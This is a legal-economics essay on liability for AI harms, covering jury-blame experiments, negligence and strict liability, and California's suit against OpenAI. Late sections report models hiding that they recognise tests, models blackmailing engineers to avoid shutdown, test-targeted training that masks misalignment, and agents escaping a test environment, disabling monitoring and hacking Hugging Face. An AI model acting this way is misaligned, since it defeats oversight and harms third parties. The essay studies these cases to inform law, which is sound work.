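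In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a mistake by a two-member team handling bank loans, such as discrimination against applicants, without learning which member had caused it. They gave a human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The best-fitting explanation was that the AI system seemed less autonomous. How much of a mind it seemed to have did not explain the difference.

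In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), average blame for the human fell from 49.7 to 36.4 when participants also had a developer to judge, while ratings of the AI system did not change. The drop was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that the pharmacist would want the developer in court with her.

Juries are sometimes right to blame the nearest human. For example, a jury that blamed the pharmacist for not looking up the two drugs would be applying the law correctly. The worry about crumple zones is more serious when she has no practical way to check the advice.

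### Judging professionals who follow or reject AI advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) used a 2020 experiment to test a prediction that doctors would risk liability by following unusual AI advice. The 2,000 American participants read about a cancer patient. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and included 1,202 Americans in its analysis.

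| AI advice and doctor's decision | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The order stayed the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The effect may also reach judges who rely on medical experts. German courts appoint these experts from among doctors, and the 248 German doctors whom Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31).

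In both years, participants judged a doctor who accepted the unusual dose no more harshly than one who rejected it. That may be reasonable for a personalised cancer treatment, but it would be wrong to be as forgiving of a pharmacist who accepted the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen without checking it.

Jurors may judge a professional more harshly for overruling an AI system that was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein with more than 1,300 people. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI system had found it.

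When both the radiologist and the AI system had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the system's "no bleed" results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

The same team later varied how the radiologist worked. In an experiment with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI system found the bleed and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. Some participants read that he had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI result, and others read that he had examined it both before and after. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 74.7% of the first group sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of the second.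 A pharmacist might similarly protect herself by forming her own view before she consults the chatbot, but this would not help the patient if she then ignored a correct warning.

### What a jury instruction would need to say in the warfarin case

Telling jurors that a chatbot cannot bear fault is not enough, since Nguyen's participants heard exactly that and many then moved its share to the victim or the user. The judge also has to explain what the remaining parties answer for. In a negligence claim against the company, the instruction might read:

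> The chatbot is not a party, and you may not give it any share of the fault. Judge the company by how it designed, tested and monitored the chatbot, and by the warnings it gave. The fact that the chatbot produced its own words does not excuse the company. One wrong answer does not prove that the company was careless. You may find the patient at fault only for something careless that she did herself. Do not increase her share because the chatbot cannot have one.

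In a negligence claim, the judge should not tell jurors to add the chatbot's share of the blame to the company's, because that would make a company liable even if it had been careful. That instruction would suit a rule like vicarious liability. In a product liability claim, the judge would ask jurors about defects instead of care.

If the pharmacist is also a defendant, the jury should compare her with a competent pharmacist and treat the chatbot's advice as one of the circumstances. Jurors should hear how often the chatbot approves dangerous drug combinations, because its overall accuracy could make her trust in it look more reasonable than it was.

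If the judge admits evidence about System A's internal workings, witnesses could say that it "contained information about the bleeding risk" rather than that it "knew" about the risk. The judge could then tell jurors to use this evidence only to decide a specific question, such as whether a cheap change to the chatbot's instructions would have produced the warning, and not to decide whether the chatbot deserves blame.

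None of these experiments tested such an instruction, and Nguyen's participants still put blame where it didn't belong after their training. A verdict form might do more if it required jurors, before giving the patient any percentage, to write down what she did, why a careful patient would have acted differently, and how it contributed to the bleed. A juror whose only answer was "she believed the chatbot" would have to explain why that was careless.

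## Choosing a rule for the incentives it gives developers

Few of a chatbot's answers reach a jury, but developers still have to estimate what verdicts and settlements will cost and decide how much to spend on avoiding them. A legislature can influence that decision by choosing among four kinds of rule: strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour or a knowledge rule. Under a safe harbour, a developer pays nothing if its system passed a fixed test. Under a knowledge rule, a developer pays only if it, or perhaps its system, knew of the danger.

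### Shavell on care and activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver's speed, for example, is a matter of care, and the number of miles she drives is her level of activity.

In the earlier Hand formula example, which uses invented figures, a developer's chatbot receives 200,000 questions a year about blood thinners. A drug-interaction check costs $400,000 a year and reduces the expected harm from $3 million to $300,000. A strictly liable developer buys the check because the check and the remaining harm together cost it $700,000, which is less than the $3 million it would otherwise owe. A developer liable only for negligence also buys the check, because it then owes nothing for the bleed that still occurs each year. Both rules lead to the same care, as long as courts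 set the negligence standard correctly.

Strict liability and negligence have different effects on the developer's level of activity, which here means how many questions its system answers. The check and the remaining harm together cost $3.50 per question. The developer pays all of that under strict liability, but only the $2 for the check under negligence. Suppose each question earns the developer $3 and benefits nobody else. Under negligence, the developer makes $1 per question and keeps going, although each answer costs society 50 cents more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the developer would lose that 50 cents itself, so it stops. Shavell shows more generally that if only the injurer can affect the risk, strict liability leads to the right care and the right amount of activity, while negligence leads only to the right care.

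Victims can often affect the risk too. The woman on warfarin, for example, can mention her medicine or read the leaflet. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that strict liability on its own gives victims no legal incentive to be careful. A defence based on the victim's carelessness restores that incentive, but Shavell showed that no ordinary liability rule leads both sides to do the right amount of the risky activity, because whoever doesn't bear the harm that remains when everyone is careful will do too much. Weak legal incentives for victims matter less for bodily injuries than for lost money, since few patients would risk a major bleed because somebody else would pay for it.

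### A narrow fix and a broad fix

In Shavell's model, a developer decides how much care to take, but real developers also decide what kind of care to take, and some precautions mainly improve test scores. Suppose that a chatbot causes harms that cost $1 million each. If the developer takes no precautions, the chatbot causes ten harms a year of a kind that the standard test covers, such as missing an interaction between two drugs named in the same question. It also causes five a year of a kind that the test does not cover, such as overlooking the patient's mention of warfarin twenty messages earlier.

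The developer can make a narrow fix by training the chatbot on questions like those in the test, or a broad fix by improving how it handles a patient's medicines throughout a conversation.

| | No fix | Narrow fix | Broad fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix | $0 | $2m | $5m |
| Tested harms a year | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Untested harms a year | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total cost to society** | $15m | $9m | $8m |
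| Developer's cost under strict liability | $15m | $9m | $8m |
| Developer's cost under negligence | $12m | $6m | $5m |
| Developer's cost under a safe harbour | $15m | $2m | $5m |
| Developer's cost if it pays only for harms it knows about | $10m | $4m | $7m |

The table assumes that a developer that fails the test is strictly liable, and that in the last row it knows only about the tested kind of harm.

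The broad fix is better for society by $1 million. A strictly liable developer chooses it, because its own costs are the same as society's. But under the safe harbour, a developer saves $3 million by choosing the narrow fix, because both fixes pass the test.

Under a negligence rule, a court would find a developer careless for stopping at the narrow fix, because the broad fix costs $3 million more but prevents $4 million more harm. The developer would have to pay for the four harms that the broad fix would have prevented, bringing its total costs to $6 million, compared with $5 million for the broad fix.

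That result depends on claimants identifying the missing precaution and proving that it would have helped them. If only half of those four succeed, the narrow fix costs the developer $4 million and is cheaper. The broad fix is cheaper only if more than three in four succeed. Strict liability has the same problem. If only half of all victims recover damages, the narrow fix costs $5.5 million and the broad one $6.5 million, and the threshold is again three in four. But strict liability claimants have less to prove, so more of them should win. Courts could also award higher damages to make up for the victims who never sue. If half recover, doubling each award restores the original incentives, which is one economic argument for punitive damages.

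A safe harbour is easy to apply, and a small company can find out in advance whether it is protected. If someone notices that the test omits a kind of harm, a legislature could add it, although developers would then have a reason to train for the new test. It would be safer to treat passing the test as evidence of care and let the patient show that a better fix was available. Rhode Island's H 8052 would have created a similar cut-off through its human-standard defence.

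### How a knowledge rule discourages looking

The last row of the table shows the problem with making liability depend on actual knowledge. A developer that knows only about the tested harms can choose the narrow fix and pay $4 million in total. Suppose its engineers then examine the model and discover the other kind of harm. The developer must then pay for every harm, so its total rises to $9 million with the narrow fix or $8 million with the broad one. Because the discovery costs the developer at least $4 million, a manager concerned only with money would tell the engineers not to look.

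Making liability depend on what the system knew would give developers worse incentives. In the warfarin case, only System A's developer would pay. A developer could then reduce its liability by removing medical information that its chatbot needs to warn users, or by making that information harder for outsiders to find.

Ramakrishnan thinks existing tort law discourages AI developers from investigating risks. A company that tests its product may create evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew this, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test and report. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable models, have no comparable regulator.

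Strict liability would only partly solve this. A developer's knowledge could still increase the damages, and evidence of what caused an injury would hurt the company more because the victim would have little else to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was involved, whereas the developer would have logs if it had kept the model on its own servers. Under either rule, the developer therefore has a reason to allow downloads, which is the riskier choice, but under negligence it also has to worry that a jury will find that choice careless.

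One remedy is constructive knowledge, which means the court treats the developer as knowing what an inspection would have shown. Suppose a $500,000 inspection would have revealed the untested harms. Under this rule, a developer that skips the inspection and chooses the narrow fix pays $9 million, while one that inspects and then chooses the broad fix pays $8.5 million, including the inspection. The developer therefore has a reason to inspect. An inspection that cost more than $1 million would cost more than it saved, and a court should not expect it. With that limit, constructive knowledge comes close to ordinary negligence, because the court asks what a reasonable developer would have found out.

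Courts should be slow to assume that a reasonable developer would have found a danger by reading the model's internal activity, since current tools for doing this are often unreliable. Complaints, chat logs and failed tests are stronger evidence of what the developer could have known.

Another remedy is to protect companies that disclose problems. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a "carrot" approach that gives developers immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Complete immunity would bring back the problem with the safe harbour, because an audited developer could choose the narrow fix and pay nothing for the five untested harms.

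It seems better to protect developers' reports of failures while keeping their duty to compensate victims. American evidence law protects repairs in a similar way. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent, so the rule avoids discouraging companies from fixing hazards. A legislature could likewise require a developer that promptly reports a failure in its own model to still compensate victims, but bar anyone from using the report to seek punitive damages.

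Protected disclosure has to accompany a rule that makes developers pay for harms they should have discovered. Under a rule based on actual knowledge, if a report could not be used to prove what the developer knew, the developer could safely investigate, report what it found, keep the narrow fix and still pay only $4 million.

Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties. A developer that loses a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such experts could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

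### When tests do not predict behaviour in use

The best argument for making a model's internals legally relevant is that its behaviour in tests may not predict its behaviour in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed how much the cars polluted on the road.

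A language model could pass safety tests for a similar reason, without anyone having planned it, if it recognises that it is being tested and doesn't say so. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did this during its audit. A developer with internal evidence that its chatbot does this can't reasonably rely on a high test score, and a court should be able to hear that evidence.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that worked mainly on the test. The paper is about alignment, meaning how reliably an AI system does what its developers and users intend and avoids harm, including in situations it was not tested on. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means, and some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000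 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. A developer could have used it to qualify for a safe harbour based on the original test.

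Training examples that looked much less like the test gave better results. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on it also did better on an automated audit. So a broad fix may sometimes be cheaper than a narrow one, unlike in the invented example. A developer that argues that a broad fix costs too much should have to show that it looked for a cheap one.

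The experiments used older Claude models and did not involve drug advice. They also support reading a model's internals less than they may seem to, because the researchers found the problem by watching how the model behaved in other situations. Volkswagen's deception came to light in much the same way, after researchers measured exhaust on the road. A court could often learn what it needs by asking whether the developer tested its chatbot on cases unlike its training data. Internal evidence would add most if the model recognised those tests too.

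### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence is too weak for the most advanced AI systems. Ramakrishnan describes and criticises two of Weil's arguments. The first is that a court applying negligence law must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, but some failures come from behaviour that scientists do not yet know how to predict or prevent. In those cases, Weil writes, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". The second is that causation may be very hard to prove when a model is opaque. Even if a developer carelessly skipped a round of safety tests, the victim must show that the tests would have prevented her injury.

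Weil would therefore have courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Someone who uses explosives is strictly liable on this basis, because the work remains dangerous however carefully they do it.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If a developer says it could not have made its model safe, a plaintiff can therefore reply that the developer should not have released it. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer, when sued over misaligned behaviour, argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

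Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the rules on causation when it is unusually hard to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would help a patient whose chatbot had no drug-interaction check. It would help less if the developer's only fault was a general failure to test, because almost any injury might seem to follow from that.

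Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts generally apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and the current Restatement excludes activities in common usage. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would still have to decide which systems to cover, and it would probably leave out a chatbot that answers questions about painkillers.

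Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence is too hard for some victims to prove, and would borrow a rule from product liability. If a model misbehaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as by encouraging suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still try to prove that it had been careful. In the invented example, a rule like this could raise the share of successful claimants above three in four, the level at which the broad fix becomes worthwhile under negligence. One version would cover a model that violates a clear safety expectation, as a health assistant arguably would if it approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin.

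### Herbosch's middle position

Herbosch also thinks that existing tort law can cope with AI, but would make developers strictly liable in many cases. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch argues that the developer is usually best placed to reduce the risk, and that making bystanders bear the harm achieves nothing if they can't avoid it. Herbosch would exempt the developer from strict liability if a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice to rely on the system, or if the system brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it. Deployers would be liable for negligence, and those who know more about the system's limits would have to take more care.

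On this view, the pharmacist who reads out a chatbot's answer should bear more of the loss if the developer had told her exactly how often the chatbot misses drug interactions. The woman at home had no such information, so her claim against the developer would be stronger.

A later article, Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect. In the warfarin case, this could hurt System B's developer more than System A's. If System B lacked the warning because someone had scanned the drug leaflets badly, its developer would be strictly liable. System A had learned the warning but failed to give it, so its developer could argue the data were good. The distinction is hard to defend because the patient's injury is the same in both cases. Herbosch's earlier article suggests extending the idea to inadequate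 training in general, which would cover both systems.

Herbosch would also consider borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical negligence. If a better-trained AI system would have given a patient a 40% chance of avoiding a $100,000 injury, she would recover $40,000. She would recover nothing under the usual rule, because 40% is less than "more likely than not". The loss of chance rule gives developers some incentive to take care even when their carelessness certainly caused some injuries but probably did not cause any particular one.

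### Harm that no developer could pay for

None of these rules works well if the harm could exceed the developer's assets. A company bankrupted by a claim loses nothing more if the damage is five times as great. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence provides better incentives than strict liability in such cases, because a developer that spends more on safety may escape liability altogether.

One of Ramakrishnan's own examples shows how limited that advantage is. A developer has assets of $5 billion, and its system could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The developer can choose one of three sets of precautions.

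| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic set. Its total cost, the sum of the first and last figures in each row, is $60 million for the basic set, $75 million for the advanced set and $205 million for the comprehensive set.

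Under negligence, a court that followed the Hand formula would require the comprehensive set. Avoiding liability would then cost the developer $200 million, so it would still choose the basic set for $60 million. It would choose the advanced set only if it expected the court to accept it. In this example, negligence can therefore improve on strict liability only if the court demands less than the Hand formula requires.

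Ramakrishnan worries that liability could make matters worse after an accident. A developer facing a ruinous claim has little left to lose, so it might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases. If a system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, but could easily have caused one that nobody could pay for or insure, the court would add an amount for the larger risk. Weil would allow this even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage, and one in a thousand incidents of that kind would lead to the $200 billion disaster. The developer could pay only $5 billion of that. Dividing the remaining $195 billion by a thousand gives $195 million in punitive damages for each incident.

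The arithmetic makes sense as a way of charging for risk, but nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million. That difference would change the award from $195 million to $195,000. The award also has a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and this one would be 195 times the compensation. For disasters on this scale, Ramakrishnan's case for regulation in advance is stronger than the case for either liability rule.

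### Benefits the developer does not receive

Strict liability can also lead a developer to withdraw a useful service. The chatbot in Shavell's comparison earned $3 a question and, with the check in place, cost $3.50 including the remaining harm. Suppose each answer is also worth $10 to patients and their doctors, which the developer cannot charge for. Society then gains from every answer, but a strictly liable developer would still stop giving them, while one liable only for negligence would continue.

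Shavell and Weil reply that the government should subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan thinks a general subsidy would not change which requests developers refuse. Suppose a user asks a model for computer code that is probably for a harmless purpose but that a criminal could misuse. A developer that must pay for any misuse has a reason to make the model refuse, whatever subsidy it receives for its work as a whole. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of request would change its decision, and no government is likely to set thousands of such subsidies correctly.

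Herbosch would let society bear some of the cost through subsidies or compulsory insurance, which resembles the no-fault compensation that Haykel calls the "net". The United States adopted such a scheme for childhood vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits threatened to drive manufacturers out of the market. The scheme can pay injured patients quickly, but manufacturers' contributions do not depend on how safe each product is. An AI scheme would need to charge developers according to their record, or the narrow fix would again be cheaper.

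### California's suit against OpenAI

A suit that California filed on 16 November 2026 shows what a claim based on foreseeability requires of a developer. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

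California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence, so a victory would not establish that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Hugging Face. But a negligence claimant could use the state's account of foreseeability. The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved unpredictably, yet deliberately tested them without the safeguards it uses in public versions. It also alleges that the test environment was flawed, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

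To answer those allegations, a developer would need to show that its containment and monitoring were adequate for models with those abilities, and that somebody followed up on the warning signs. It could be liable even if it could not have predicted the exact route the agents took, just as the employer in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* was liable even though it could not have foreseen the explosion. The state's account also does not depend on whether the agents understood that they were attacking a real company.

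*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That claim may help OpenAI show that it met the industry's standard, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. The spokesman added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

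Product liability would fit this incident poorly, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them. A safe harbour for models that pass a test before release would not have prevented the harm, which occurred during testing. The California Attorney General's Office says in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This is close to the economic argument for strict liability, which would make the developer bear the costs that its experiments impose on others. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky.

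The suit also illustrates the problem with disclosure, because a developer could take it as a reason to publish either less or more. According to Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could disable monitoring, and the company's later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also complains that the company's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. If the law kept prompt reports from being used to set penalties, but still let courts order repairs and compensation, developers would have a better reason to publish more.
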